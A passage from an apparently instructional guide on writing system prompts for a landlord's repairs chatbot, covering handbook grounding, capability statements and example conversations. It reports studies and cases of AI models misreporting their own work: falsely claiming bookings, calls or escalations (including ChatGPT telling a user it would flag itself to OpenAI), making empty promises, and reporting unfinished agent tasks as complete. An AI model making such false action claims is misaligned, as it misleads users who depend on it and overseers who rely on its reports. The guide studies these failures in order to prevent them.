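Conflicting instructions do more harm than mildly worded ones. Just before the grounding sentence, Sparrow's prompt described Sparrow as knowing a lot, which does little to encourage a model to rely on the search results. An instruction to "always resolve the tenant's problem" would also conflict with declining to answer. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* describes GPT-6 Astra as better at following long instructions but more sensitive to their contents, and warns that unclear or conflicting guidance can make it stop and block work early. A landlord who adds the grounding instruction to an existing prompt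 should therefore reread the rest for conflicts.

The providers disagree somewhat about where to put the instruction. Google recommends putting the most important restrictions at the end, because Gemini 3 may drop prohibitions that come too early in a complex request. For long documents, OpenAI advised putting GPT-4.1's instructions both before and after the documents, or before them if the instructions appear only once. These recommendations are for different models, and an operator can follow both by keeping the full instruction in the system prompt and having the harness repeat its final prohibitions after the search results.

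Google also reports that the model sometimes stops at the first relevant match when the information is spread over several places, and suggests opening the question with words such as "Based on the entire document above". In the repairs handbook, an exception for bank holidays might be in the passage after the 24-hour rule, so the instruction should be to read every passage before answering.

### The finished instruction

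Given these choices, the landlord's grounding instruction could read as follows. It is meant for a system prompt that has the emergency instructions and the repairs office's contact details elsewhere.

> Answer tenants' questions from the repairs handbook. Support every statement about repairs, time limits, charges or the landlord's rules with handbook passages that the search has returned in this conversation. Greetings, thanks, questions to the tenant and explanations of everyday words need no passage. If the tenant describes a danger, such as a smell of gas, give the emergency instructions in this prompt first, without waiting for a search. Read all the passages before you answer, and look for exceptions. You may combine passages, do arithmetic and apply a rule to the tenant's case, using only the passages, the current date and time, and what the tenant has told you. If you cannot tell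 whether a rule covers the case, give the rule and explain what is unclear. If the question assumes something that the passages contradict, correct it. If two passages disagree, give both with their revision dates and refer the tenant to the repairs office. If the passages answer only part of the question, answer that part and name the part that is missing. If they answer none of it, search once more in different words. For anything you still cannot find, write "I couldn't find that in the repairs handbook" and refer the tenant to the repairs office. Name the section in your sentence, for example "Under section 4.2 of the handbook", using only section numbers that the search has returned. Copy time limits and charges exactly. Do not fill a gap with a guess or with what other landlords do, and do not treat the handbook's silence as a yes or a no.

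This is much longer than Sparrow's sentence, and OpenAI finds that shorter prompts often work better with GPT-5.5. The landlord should remove any clause that makes no difference in testing.

Suppose the tenant who reported the boiler on Monday evening now asks whether the repair is late and whether the landlord will refund the electricity. The assistant should reply that under section 4.2 the landlord had 24 hours, so the deadline passed at six on Tuesday evening. It should add that it couldn't find anything about refunds in the repairs handbook, and explain how to contact the repairs office.

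## Telling the model what it cannot do in the world

The instruction to answer from the handbook does little for the third tenant, who has a leaking tap and wants a plumber tomorrow morning. A model could follow everything in that instruction about passages and section numbers and still end with "I'll get someone out to you", because it may generate that as a polite closing rather than a statement about repairs. The prompt therefore also needs a capability statement, which sets out what the system can and cannot do.

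### Done, in progress, promised and offered

A false action claim can report an action as done, describe it as under way, promise it or offer it. The repairs assistant could make any of these claims about the plumber:

| Form | What the assistant writes | What the tenant then does |
|---|---|---|
| **Done** | "I've booked a plumber for nine tomorrow." | The tenant takes the morning off work. |
| **In progress** | "I'm just checking who's available." | The tenant waits for another message. |
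| **Promised** | "Someone from the repairs team will ring you this afternoon." | The tenant waits for the call instead of ringing the office. |
| **Offered** | "Would you like me to book a plumber?" | The tenant says yes, and the assistant has to take the offer back or make a second false claim. |

Claims that something is in progress are easy to overlook because each one sounds harmless. In one conversation from *PersonaChatBench* (2026), which tests chat assistants with simulated users, a customer wanted to return boots without a receipt. The assistant could look up the account by writing a marker in square brackets. It announced a look-up or a check in seven consecutive replies, but the marker never appeared, even after the customer complained of hearing this several times. The model, Muse Glimmer 30B, ran no tool in 660 of its 1,452 customer service conversations, though the harness may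 have discarded calls that the model did write.

Promises are false in a slightly different way, since the time for keeping them has not yet come. Tang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Commitments*, call a promise empty if nothing in the system could carry it out. The system may lack the tool, as when a model without email promises to email a summary. It may not be running at the right time, as when a model promises a reminder tomorrow but runs only when the user writes. Or the promise may depend on a person the model cannot instruct, as in "a colleague will call you back". Anyone who knows how the operator has set up the system can recognise an empty promise as soon as the model makes it.

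Researchers disagree about whether offers count as false claims. Lee (2026), in *Protective Capacity Hallucination*, counts "do you want me to call the staff?" as one, because the model cannot call them whatever the user answers. Tang and colleagues exclude offers, because the model runs again when the user replies. That makes sense for an offer to draft a message, which the model can do in its next turn. But an offer to book a plumber should count as a false claim, because the repairs assistant could not book one if the user said yes.

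In 2025, ChatGPT made a convincing claim of this kind to Allan Brooks, a user who had realised that it had been encouraging his delusions, including supposed mathematical breakthroughs. When Brooks demanded that it report itself to OpenAI, ChatGPT replied that it was "going to escalate this conversation internally right now for review by OpenAI" (Fortune, 2025). According to Futurism, it added that phrases such as "report yourself" automatically triggered an internal flag, and that OpenAI's safety teams would review the session manually.

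Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher who analysed the conversation, reported instead that ChatGPT could not trigger a human review or check whether an automatic system had flagged anything. An accurate reply would have stated both limits and told Brooks how to contact OpenAI directly. The repairs assistant's prompt likewise needs to include what the assistant cannot check. If a tenant asks whether the office has received a repair request, answering "yes, it's in the system" would be as unfounded as claiming to have sent it.

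### Sparrow's rule and its two sample replies

One of DeepMind's 23 rules for Sparrow was "Do not claim to take any actions in the real world", with a note that the agent can only converse and cannot, for example, send emails. Glaese and colleagues used the rule for rating and training but did not include it in Sparrow's prompt.

To test a rule, DeepMind asked people to steer a conversation towards a violation and then judge whether the model had broken the rule. The rule against claiming real-world actions received 1,435 ratings, of which 27% recorded a violation, the fifth-highest rate among the 23 rules. The rate was 41% for the rule against claiming feelings or opinions and 8% for the rule against specific legal advice. The 27% figure does not estimate how often Sparrow claimed real-world actions in ordinary use, because the ratings cover many models from different stages of the project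 and most come from people who were trying to cause a violation.

The limits appear in a sample reply in the prompt, and this reply differs between the two versions. In the version without search, the user asks what day it is, and Sparrow replies that it has no connection to the outside world except the conversation, cannot take actions in the real world, and does not know what day it is or where the user is.

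In the version with search, the user asks about today's weather. Sparrow's reply now lists Google search among its connections and no longer mentions the day, because the program now writes the date into the prompt. Sparrow still doesn't know where the user is, so it offers to search for the weather and asks for a location. When the user answers London, Sparrow searches for the weather there.

A capability statement has to match the system it describes. If an operator copied the first reply into the version with search, the model might tell users it doesn't know the date even though the date is a few lines above. With the second reply in the version without search, the model might offer searches it cannot run, as Gopher did when a user asked about Prague Castle.

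Even the second reply is slightly inaccurate in saying that Sparrow "can't take any actions in the real world at all", since a search sends a query to Google. Most users would understand the phrase, but it becomes less useful as a system gains tools, because it is unclear which tools act in the real world. A list of specific actions the system can't take, such as booking and telephoning, is less ambiguous.

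Both replies also explain the limits with the phrase "For safety reasons". This may have been accurate for a research system at DeepMind, but it would be false for the repairs assistant, which cannot book a plumber because the landlord has not connected it to a booking system. A tenant might also take the phrase to mean that the leaking tap is unsafe, so the assistant should give the true reason or none.

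Glaese and colleagues also softened the claim in Gopher's prompt that it "can do pretty much anything". In their prompt for Sparrow without search, they wrote that it can "figure out pretty much anything", which is still an exaggeration but doesn't suggest that it can act. They left the claim out of the prompt with search.

### A job title without stated limits

A prompt can imply abilities it doesn't mention. "You are the assistant for a water park" doesn't mention radios or security staff, but a human assistant at a water park would probably have access to both. In the summer of 2026, Lee tested how eight models, including Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.5 Flash, GPT-5.6 and Grok 4.5, respond to this sort of prompt. None had tools, and the system prompt gave the model a service role without stating what it could do.

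Lee then presented each model with a quarrel or an injury and checked whether it claimed an action it could not perform. In some conditions, one person told the story and asked for help. In others, the people involved argued in front of the model. Lee ran 100 sessions per model in each of 17 conditions, for a total of 13,600 sessions.

Many models claimed to be calling the police or sending paramedics. One model, playing a flight attendant's assistant, told a passenger with a coffee burn, "I'm going to gently fan your arm with my hand". The table gives the average share of sessions that included such a claim. The first two columns cover six scenes in a water park, bar, restaurant, park and library, and the last covers two scenes of violence between partners.

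| Model | Service scene, one person tells the story | Service scene, the parties argue | Partner violence, the parties argue |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Claude Sonnet 5** | 10.0% | 97.0% | 6.0% |
| **Gemini 3.5 Flash** | 18.3% | 100.0% | 20.0% |
| **GPT-5.6** | 16.2% | 44.2% | 0.0% |
| **Grok 4.5** | 18.3% | 76.8% | 0.0% |
| **Llama 3.3 70B** | 71.0% | 93.3% | 0.0% |
| **Qwen3 235B** | 33.8% | 47.7% | 1.5% |
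| **Gemma 3 27B** | 48.3% | 98.0% | 28.5% |
| **Mistral Large** | 4.0% | 80.5% | 5.5% |

The seriousness of the situation does not explain these differences. In the restaurant, two customers argued over a table and nobody was hurt, yet six of the eight models made a false claim in at least 97% of sessions. One of the partner-violence scenes involved a blade and a head injury, and four of the eight models made a false claim in at most 2% of sessions. Gemini reached 40% in one of the two partner-violence scenes and Gemma reached 40% in the other, so Lee's description of the rates as near the floor in all eight models is too strong. When one partner told the story alone, no model made a false claim.

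The lower rates in the first column are more relevant to a landlord's assistant, which will mostly hear from one tenant at a time. These rates are averages, though, and one scene stands out. In it, a water-park guest reported that someone had moved the guest's belongings in a dispute over a place by the pool and hurt the guest's shoulder and back with a parasol. Claude made a false claim in 57% of these sessions, GPT in 95%, and Gemini and Grok in all of them. A tenant's complaint about a neighbour's leak is arguably closer to this dispute than to a violent crime.

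Lee attributes the false claims to models inferring their abilities from their role. Training encourages models to help everywhere, but for most situations it doesn't teach them what to do when they cannot act. The exceptions are a few well-known dangers, such as partner violence. When one partner told the story, each of the eight models gave a crisis line in at least 76% of sessions. In the water-park scenes where the parties argued, models rarely mentioned a crisis line, and they made the usual false claims instead of directing people to staff.

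From this, Lee concludes that operators could prevent most such claims by specifying what the system can and cannot do. The explanation is plausible, but the experiment did not test the remedy, since no condition added a capability statement to the prompt. The partner-violence results suggest that training can suppress false claims, but a few sentences in a prompt might have a much weaker effect. Lee also had no access to the models' training data and treats its role as an inference.

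The rates are also hard to apply elsewhere. They count offers such as "I can help contact venue management", and Lee used a single code for every kind of claim, so it is unclear how many sessions contained an outright statement that help was coming. Each condition had only one wording. The scenes in which people argued included an instruction to reply in a structured format, which may have contributed to the higher rates. However, the same instruction had little effect in most of the partner-violence sessions.

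### Experiments with a capability statement

Tang and colleagues tested the remedy directly. They wrote 293 requests for something to happen later, such as a reminder, a call from a staff member or a summary the next morning. They gave these to four small open-weight models (8 to 14 billion parameters) under three kinds of system prompt.

The first prompt had no capability statement. The second added a few facts: the model runs only when the user writes, cannot act between messages or after the conversation, does not remember past conversations, and cannot contact anyone. The third listed what the model could not do. It banned promising or offering to act later, and saying that an action was done unless a tool call had done it. It also told the model to state plainly what it could not do and to help with what it could do now.

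The experiment also included systems with tools. In the table below, a failure is a false report of a completed action, a promise the model could not keep, or one it could have kept but made without calling the necessary tool. The last column gives the share of feasible requests that the model declined.

| Capability statement | Failures, no tools | Failures, with a scheduling tool | Feasible requests declined, with a scheduling tool |
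|---|---|---|---|
| **None** | 45.9% | 14.8% | 6.9% |
| **Facts** | 25.0% | 14.7% | 8.8% |
| **Facts and rules** | 5.3% | 10.4% | 15.7% |

For a system without tools, stating the facts removed nearly half the failures, and adding rules removed most of the rest. The longer statement differed from the shorter one in several ways, including a more concrete list of forbidden actions, so the experiment doesn't show which rule caused the further improvement. An operator who wants the full effect should probably include the facts, the bans and something useful for the system to do instead.

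Some of the results are especially relevant to the repairs assistant. Tang and colleagues repeated the experiment with the model as a support agent for an invented energy company. Without tools or a capability statement, this agent failed in 30.6% of replies, less often than the general assistant, and the facts reduced that to 15.2%. But 27.3% of its promises of later action were on behalf of a colleague or a team, compared with 1.3% for the general assistant. Speaking for an organisation evidently encourages a model to promise action by its staff. When users asked for someone to get in touch, the failure rate averaged over both roles fell from 24% to 16% with the facts and to 1% with the facts and rules.

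Failures were more persistent with other requests. When users asked a model without memory to remember something for next time, 82% of replies failed without a statement, and 28% still failed with the facts and rules. A tenant who writes "remember I've got a dog when you send someone" could easily get a promise that the assistant cannot keep.

These percentages are probably somewhat high, because the automatic checker flagged some replies that people judged acceptable. Allowing for every such disagreement, Tang and colleagues estimate that the 45.9% figure should be at least 31.5%. The comparisons between prompts are more reliable because the same checker graded all of them.

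Larger models need less help with this. GPT-6.1 Sol failed in 4.4% of replies without tools or a statement, and in 1.7% with the facts. In 5,860 replies across all the systems, it never falsely reported an action as done. GPT-6.1 Sol was the judge model, so it graded its own answers.

This looks much better than Lee's results for large models, but the tests were different. Lee's users were in distress or in the middle of an argument, and Lee counted offers, which Tang and colleagues did not. A model that declines to set a reminder may still promise help to someone with water coming through the ceiling. A capability statement takes only a few lines, so it is worth including even with a strong model.

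Such empty promises were rare in ordinary chats. Tang and colleagues estimated about 0.39 per 1,000 replies in a sample of ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024, after correcting for false alarms. Few of those users had asked for anything to happen later. Almost everyone who writes to a repairs desk wants somebody to act, so the rate there could be far higher.

### When the system has some tools

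Suppose the landlord later gives the assistant a booking tool. The assistant can now book a plumber, so a ban on every claim of action would be wrong. The rule has to allow each claim only when a result from the tool supports it.

Pysklo, Zhuravel and Watson (2026), in *Agent-Diff*, offer useful categories for the errors that remain. They gave nine models 224 office tasks in copies of commercial services, such as Slack and Google Calendar, and compared the records before and after each attempt. Three of their error categories apply directly to a booking tool:

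- In an outcome hallucination, the model claims that it completed the task despite evidence that it did not. The booking tool replies that no appointments are free, and the assistant tells the tenant that the plumber is coming at nine.
- In an action hallucination, the model claims an action that does not appear in the record. The assistant says that it has booked the plumber but never called the tool.
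- In a capability hallucination, the model believes that a tool can do something it cannot, or invents a function. The assistant tries to use the booking tool to refund the tenant's electricity.

An outcome hallucination can happen even when the model uses its tools. In one trace, Claude Haiku 4.5 had to create a "hub" for documents in Box, a file-storage service, and add a set of result files to it. It had no documentation for the hub feature, so it tried the collections feature instead. The service returned empty values, and the only collection the model could find was "Favorites". In its final summary, the model still claimed to have created the hub, added eight files and verified the result.

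With the right documentation, the same model created the hub, added the files and listed the hub's contents before it reported success. Across the models, relevant documentation reduced the share of runs with a hallucination by 21.2 percentage points. So it also helps to tell a model what it can do. Explaining how to use a booking tool, for example, should make the model less likely to invent a booking.

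Pysklo and colleagues found hallucinations in 36.8% of the analysed runs, ranging from 12.3% for DeepSeek-V3.2 to 61.7% for Llama 4 Scout. These figures include fabrications other than false action claims, such as references to information that the model had never received. They used a judge model, Gemini 3 Flash, to label the errors.

A model can also give a false report after skipping a step. In another trace, a model planned to delete an old calendar, never did, and reported that every task was complete. Pysklo and colleagues classify this as a reasoning failure, but the user still receives a false report. A rule that allows the assistant to report only what a tool result confirms covers both errors, and a program can later check the reply against the log of tool calls.

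The assistant's confirmation should match what the booking tool returns. If the tool returns "request received", the assistant can say that it has sent a request, but not that a plumber will come at nine. If the tool returns an appointment and a reference number, the assistant should give the tenant both. If the tool returns an error, the assistant should say that the booking did not go through and give the tenant the telephone number. If the tool needs a time or an address, the assistant should ask for it before saying anything about a booking.

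A model can also err by denying an ability it has. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026), a study of real conversations, counts both false limits and false abilities as ways a chatbot misrepresents itself. In the experiment with a scheduling tool, the facts and rules more than doubled the share of feasible requests that the models declined, even though the statement named the tools and included an instruction to call them. This share varied a lot between models. Without any capability statement, Qwen3.5 9B declined 15.0% of feasible requests, while Llama 3.1 8B declined 0.5%.

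The same Llama model often made empty promises when it had no tools, but was the most likely of the four models to use them when it had them. With a memory tool, it saved something in 62.8% of replies and falsely reported saving something in 2.0%. The other three models used the tool in under 20% of replies and falsely reported using it in 10.9% to 15.7%. For models like these three, an instruction to call the tool immediately is as important as one not to claim calls they haven't made.

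Tenants will keep asking for plumbers, so the landlord could also give the model a tool that sends repair requests to the office. Some promises that would have been false would then be true. In the energy company experiment, a support agent with access to a ticketing system backed 23.9% of its replies with a ticket or a referral to staff. The landlord's staff would have to read the tickets, though, because an unread request helps the tenant no more than an invented booking.

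An out-of-date statement can cause either kind of error. The assistant may turn tenants away if the landlord adds a booking tool but leaves "you cannot book repairs" in the prompt, and it may promise bookings if the landlord removes the tool but leaves a statement that it can book them. Tang and colleagues generated their factual statements from each system's settings. The landlord's harness could similarly generate the statement from the list of tools it sends the model, so that changing the list also updates the statement.

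### The repairs assistant's capability statement

For now, the assistant can only search the handbook and reply. It told the first tenant, "The landlord fixes a boiler with no hot water within 24 hours." This is true and supported by the handbook, but the tenant may think that describing the fault to the landlord's assistant started the 24 hours. If the tenant hasn't told anyone else, no one will come to fix the boiler. The statement therefore has to make clear that a message to the assistant does not report a fault.

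The word "we" creates a similar problem. Lee accepts "we can help you" after the model has directed someone to real staff, because "we" then refers to those staff. But "we'll fix it within 24 hours" sounds as if the model has arranged a repair, even if it was meant to describe the landlord's policy. Writing "the landlord" instead of "we" is safer.

The statement could read as follows, after the emergency instructions in the system prompt:

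> You can search the repairs handbook and reply in this chat. You cannot book, change or cancel a repair, send anyone out, phone, text or email anyone, or pass a message to staff. You cannot see repair records, so you do not know whether the office has received a report or when someone will come. You can write only when the tenant writes to you, and you do not remember earlier chats. A message to you does not report a fault to the landlord. Never say or suggest that you have done, are doing or will do anything you cannot do, and never offer to do it. Do not promise that staff will act. You may give the handbook's time limits, but call them the landlord's limits, write "the landlord", not "we", and remind the tenant to report the fault if they have not done so. When a tenant wants a repair, say in one sentence that you cannot arrange it. Tell them to phone the repairs office on 01632 960123,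 and say briefly what to report. Then answer any part of the question that the handbook may cover, and search it before you say that you cannot help.

The telephone number is as important as the bans. "I can't do that" is honest but leaves the tenant with a leaking tap, and a model trained to be helpful may add something more comforting. Lee's results offer some support for giving the model a person to refer users to, because the sessions with false claims usually didn't direct the user clearly to real help. But the evidence is mixed. In the aircraft scene, Llama's rate of false claims fell from 33% when the passenger asked for help to zero when a crew member was present, but Grok's rose from zero to 100%.

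The landlord should leave the office's opening hours out of the statement unless someone will keep them up to date. The same applies to anything else that depends on the landlord's practice. For example, the assistant should not tell tenants that the chat is private if the landlord keeps the transcripts.

With this statement, the assistant could reply to the third tenant: "I can't book a plumber or pass this on to the repairs office. You can phone them on 01632 960123 to report the leaking kitchen tap and ask for a visit tomorrow morning." It could then search the handbook for the time limit on leaking taps, so that the tenant would know whether asking for tomorrow morning is realistic.

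## Writing the example conversations

The landlord's prompt now has rules for answering from the handbook and rules about what the assistant cannot do, but even careful rules leave a lot open. An instruction to explain what is unclear doesn't specify how long the explanation should be or how doubtful a case must be before it counts as unclear. A sample exchange shows a finished reply to a particular question, and the model tends to write its next reply the same way.

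### What an example adds to a rule

The effect on format is the easiest to measure. In *When Does Few-Shot Prompting Help?*, Dwivedi and Soni (2026) asked five models to sort 200 news articles into four categories and reply with only the category's name. Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.53 out of 1 without examples and 0.86 with one example. The model is unlikely to have learned four categories from one article, so most of the gain probably came from seeing the answer format.

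Anthropic calls examples one of the most reliable ways to steer the format, tone and structure of Claude's replies. A two-sentence sample reply to a tenant with no hot water is much more specific than the instruction "Be brief and friendly", which many different replies could satisfy.

An example can also show how to handle a borderline case. A sample reply to the tenant with lukewarm water would probably show a model what counts as "unclear" better than a definition would. But models may learn decisions from examples less readily than they learn form. Dwivedi and Soni cite older work by Min and others, in which models did almost as well with randomly labelled examples as with correctly labelled ones on several classification tasks. It is therefore safer to state each decision as a rule and demonstrate it too.

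Glaese and colleagues evidently expected their examples to affect Sparrow's behaviour. To make it easier for raters to provoke rule violations, they wrote a second prompt without most of the exchanges in which Sparrow declines to answer. They also removed the sentences that described Sparrow as respectful and truthful.

### Reading Sparrow's examples

Sparrow's prompt for answering with evidence contains nine user messages, and Sparrow searches after seven of them.

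| What the user asks | What Sparrow does |
|---|---|
| **What colour the sky is** | It replies "Blue" without searching. |
| **"Why?"** | It searches for why the sky is blue and explains in two short sentences. |
| **Who "Raleigh" was** | It searches for "Rayleigh", the spelling in the previous passage, and answers without mentioning the mistake. |
| **Why the Nobel Prize is considered prestigious** | It disclaims personal opinions and attributes a reason to a BBC News article. |
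| **What the weather is, and then "I'm in London"** | It asks for the location, then searches. |
| **What sport to do in hot weather** | It calls the question subjective and lists sports from an article instead of choosing one. |
| **What year Big Ben was transported from Paris** | It searches for "big ben" and corrects the user. |
| **Who designed "the tower"** | It works out which tower the user means and searches for the architect. |

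Much of what the example conversations teach is in their search queries. Sparrow fills in what "why" refers to, fixes the spelling and leaves Paris out of the query about Big Ben, because a query with that false premise could have returned pages that repeat it. Similarly, if a tenant writes "since you have three days to fix my boiler", the model should search for the time limit on boiler repairs and leave out "three days".

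The replies are short, from one word to a little over fifty. Their tone suits a chat with a curious stranger, but a landlord should not copy all of it. Sparrow begins its correction about Big Ben by calling the question "very strange", which would sound rude to a tenant who had misremembered a time limit.

Two of the replies set a bad example for grounding. The Nobel Prize reply includes an unsupported remark about how hard the prize is to get, which teaches the model that it may add such remarks to a supported answer. In the other reply, Sparrow answers a question about hot weather by suggesting swimming, tennis and street hockey. The source is an article on staying active in summer, but the excerpt Sparrow is given never mentions heat. The excerpt is a mild case of a near-miss passage, one on the right topic that lacks the fact asked for, and Sparrow uses it as if it answered the question.

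A more serious gap is that all seven searches return something Sparrow can use, so the prompt includes no example of how to respond when a search fails to find the answer. A narrow experiment with small models in *Can Small Language Models Be Fine-Tuned to Reliably Reason about Cardinal Directions?* (2026) suggests how this can go wrong. Its prompt had the same gap, since all sixteen examples gave enough information to work out a direction. When the test questions left out some of that information, the model still answered confidently and scored 0.21%.

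The prompt for Sparrow without search has a different fault. When the user asks how clever Sparrow is, it replies, "I'm a genius", and adds that it is "particularly proud" of its creativity, three exchanges after telling the user that it doesn't feel emotions. A model can learn to boast from this as easily as it learns the format. The reply also conflicts with DeepMind's rule against claiming feelings, and it remained in the prompt meant to make violations easier.

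### Teaching a model to prefer the passage to its memory

For most of Sparrow's searches, the model didn't need the passage, because Chinchilla could very probably answer from memory why the sky is blue, who Rayleigh was and where Big Ben is. Only London's weather and the list of sports clearly had to come from the search results. When the model could answer from memory, an example looks the same whichever source the answer came from, so it does little to show the model which to use.

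Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Context-faithful Prompting for Large Language Models*, tested this directly. They took factual questions that a model could answer from memory and altered the accompanying passages to support a different answer. In one passage, they replaced Lady Gaga with Bosco as the performer at the 2017 Super Bowl halftime show. A model that relied on the passage would answer "Bosco". They then calculated how often the model kept to its memory:

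memorisation ratio = (original answers) ÷ (original answers + altered answers)

A ratio of zero means that the model never gave the original answer. Zhou and colleagues tried two ways of lowering the ratio. The first was to present the passage as a narrator's statement and ask for the narrator's opinion: Bob said that Bosco headlined the show, so who performed, in Bob's opinion? Someone asked for a fact may answer from memory, but someone asked for Bob's opinion has to look at what Bob said. The second was to include up to sixteen examples whose passages and answers had been altered in the same way. For comparison, they also tried ordinary examples with true answers. These are the ratios for GPT-3.5:

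| Wording of the question | No examples | Ordinary examples | Altered examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Plain** | 35.2% | 53.3% | 7.0% |
| **Narrator's opinion** | 11.0% | 32.1% | 3.9% |
| **Narrator's opinion, plus an instruction to read the passage** | 9.1% | 29.3% | 3.0% |

Each method worked alone, and they worked best together. Surprisingly, GPT-3.5 relied on its memory more often with ordinary examples than with no examples (middle column). The same examples improved its format, so an operator who checked only the format would have thought they were working. With the plain wording, the share of replies that contained only the exact altered answer rose from 6.2% to 35.1%.

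One account of how models use examples helps to explain this. According to Dwivedi and Soni, Xie and others proposed that a model treats examples as evidence about which task it is doing. Suppose the two possible tasks are reading the passage and recalling a fact. Each example then changes the odds between them:

new odds of reading over recall = old odds × P(answer | reading) ÷ P(answer | recall)

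An example barely changes the odds between reading and recall when the passage agrees with the model's memory, because both are about equally likely to produce the sample answer. A model recalling facts would almost never answer "Bosco", so an example with that answer is strong evidence for reading.

This explains why ordinary examples may not help, but not why they did harm. Zhou and colleagues point out that the questions came from a dataset built on Wikipedia, so a series of examples looks like a general-knowledge quiz, which a model can answer without the passages. Ordinary examples sometimes helped. They lowered the ratio slightly for Llama-2-7B, from 44.6% to 41.1%, while altered examples lowered it to 8.4%. They also helped GPT-3.5 a little on a different task, identifying the relation between two people or things in a passage.

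Altered examples did not make GPT-3.5 worse at answering from unaltered passages. With the plain wording, its replies contained the right answer 93.6% of the time when it had these examples and 92.1% of the time when it had none.

Zhou and colleagues also tested abstention on 113 multiple-choice questions about recent news, some with search results that lacked the answer. For those questions, GPT-3.5 chose "I don't know" 30.6% of the time with the plain wording, 83.3% with the opinion wording, and 89.8% with the opinion wording plus an instruction and three examples. It never missed an answer that was in the search results. The full combination raised Llama-2's correct abstentions from 14.3% to 91.8%, but lowered its accuracy on answerable questions from 88.7% to 43.5%.

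Both models are now more than three years old, so the percentages are out of date, but the reasoning still applies to choosing examples. Most of a landlord's rules are unfamiliar to the model, but an example is most useful where the handbook differs from what landlords usually do. The landlord can't make tenants ask about Bob's opinion, but a reply that begins "Under section 4.2 of the handbook" similarly presents the answer as someone's stated rule.

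The altered examples teach a model to trust the passage, but they also reward it for repeating something false. In *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (2026), small models told to abstain rarely answered when the passages lacked the answer, but answered far more often when a passage supported a wrong answer. The examples for the repairs assistant should therefore contradict common expectations about landlords, but not established facts about gas or electricity.

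### Whether current models still need examples

Chat models already follow instructions well, so examples help them less. In *TextReasoningBench* (2026), four examples usually improved GPT-5.2's scores on text classification by 1% to 3%, and by nearly 4% on a sarcasm detection test. The much smaller Qwen3-8B often gained more than 10%, though its score fell on one set of questions.

How much examples help depends as much on the task as on the model. In *Few-Shot Degradation Is Not What It Seems*, Ovcharov (2026) tested examples with twelve open-weight models, ten of which produced usable answers. On average, examples raised accuracy by 24 percentage points when the models sorted news by topic, but by only 3.4 points when they predicted the outcomes of Ukrainian court cases. Ovcharov had cut the legal examples to 300 characters to fit them into the smaller models' prompts, which may have removed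 much of their value.

Some chat models do worse with examples. In Dwivedi and Soni's experiment, Llama 4 Scout did best with none. Llama 3.3 70B's score fell from 0.91 without examples to 0.64 with two, even after the researchers corrected a marking program that had rejected wordy answers.

Recent models can still learn from examples when the pattern is new to them. In *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs* (2026), GPT-6.1 Terra, with its reasoning turned off, exceeded 80% accuracy on a puzzle about an unfamiliar arrangement of fruit names when given 32 examples. A model also could not have learned a landlord's preferred way of declining a request during training, although that preference is far simpler to describe in words.

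Sample reasoning can lower the accuracy of reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. In *From Harm to Help*, Wang, Liang and colleagues (2025) gave five of these models high-quality worked solutions, chosen for their similarity to each test question. On a mathematics competition, one solution lowered accuracy by roughly 6 to 16 percentage points, and three lowered it by up to 35. The models sometimes copied steps from a problem that only looked similar. In one case, a worked example split the digits 1 to 8 into two groups with sums of around 18. The new problem used the same digits but asked about divisibility by 22, and the model split them the same way.

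*Soft Guidance Starts to Outperform CoT Prompting as LLMs Improve* (2026) reports a similar effect with solutions written by people. Mathstral, a model specialised in mathematics, solved 83.8% of school-level problems without the solutions and at most 74.1% with them. In *Absurd World* (2026), a test whose problems take place in worlds with altered rules, DeepSeek-R1 solved every problem without examples but only 88% to 98% with them.

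These experiments mostly scored short answers to questions with one right solution. None measured whether a reply stayed within a handbook or promised a plumber. The landlord mainly wants to control the form of a reply, and *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (2025) found that worked examples still aligned the format of strong models' answers, though they rarely improved the models' reasoning.

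The landlord should first test the rules without examples, then add one for each kind of reply that still goes wrong. The examples should show finished replies and leave the reasoning to the model. OpenAI warns that prompts written for older models often specify too much of the process, which can make GPT-5.5's answers mechanical.

### Copied facts, copied refusals and the order of examples

A model can copy an example's content along with its form. *In-Context Collapse in Vision-Language Models and How to Mitigate it?* (2026) gave a small image-reading model a single labelled example. The model repeated that example's label in 83% of its answers, and its accuracy fell to 43%. A current chat model is unlikely to copy this crudely, but the repairs assistant could still give a real tenant a time limit from an example, because a passage in a sample exchange looks just like a passage from the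 handbook.

The landlord can reduce this risk by giving the sample passages section numbers that the real handbook doesn't use, such as 91.2. The harness already compares every section number in a reply with those the search returned, so it would reject a reply that cited section 91.2. It would not detect a time limit copied from an example if the reply cited a real section number beside it. Anthropic also recommends wrapping each example in tags so that Claude can distinguish it from the instructions. This seems better than placing the examples before the tenant's first message as if they were earlier turns, because the model might then respond as if this tenant had already asked about a broken light.

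Models can also imitate refusals in the examples. *Abstain-R1* (2026) tested a prompt with five examples, one with an unanswerable question, on questions that didn't involve retrieved passages. With the examples, Qwen2.5 3B refused 59.2% of unanswerable questions, up from 9.4%, but it also refused 23.2% of answerable ones, up from 18.8%. The example mainly taught the 7B version what to include in a refusal. That model refused slightly fewer unanswerable questions than before, but the share that it both refused and correctly explained rose from 2.3% to 36.7%.

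One unanswerable example in five gave the best balance in the researchers' pilot study, but this may not hold for other models. A prompt can also make a model more cautious without making it better at choosing when to refuse. In *Can LLMs Refuse Questions They Do Not Know?*, Pan, Xu and colleagues (2025) gave models four system prompts telling them to be more cautious or more willing to answer. The prompts changed how often models refused, but had much less effect on how well their refusals matched the questions they would have got wrong. Those questions tested the models' own knowledge, whereas a passage gives a model more information to use.

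The position of the examples can also matter. Cobbina and Zhou (2025), in *Where to show Demos in Your Prompt*, moved the same five examples around the prompts of ten open-weight models. Placing them at the start of the system prompt gave the most accurate and stable results on average. Placing them after the user's question changed more than 30% of the answers on question-answering tasks without improving accuracy. Larger models were generally less sensitive to position, and the best position varied between models. The system prompt is a natural place for the repairs assistant's examples because they stay the same for every tenant.

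The landlord should avoid putting a refusal last, in case the model copies the most recent reply, and should use only a few examples. *The Few-shot Dilemma* (Tang, Tuncel and colleagues, 2025) found that adding too many relevant examples made some models worse at classifying software requirements. In Dwivedi and Soni's experiment, Llama 3.1 8B lost almost all the improvement from the first example once the prompt contained eight.

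### Four exchanges for the repairs assistant

The landlord could start with these four exchanges. The passages are invented for the examples, and the telephone number comes from the capability statement.

| | Tenant's message | Retrieved passage | Assistant's reply |
|---|---|---|---|
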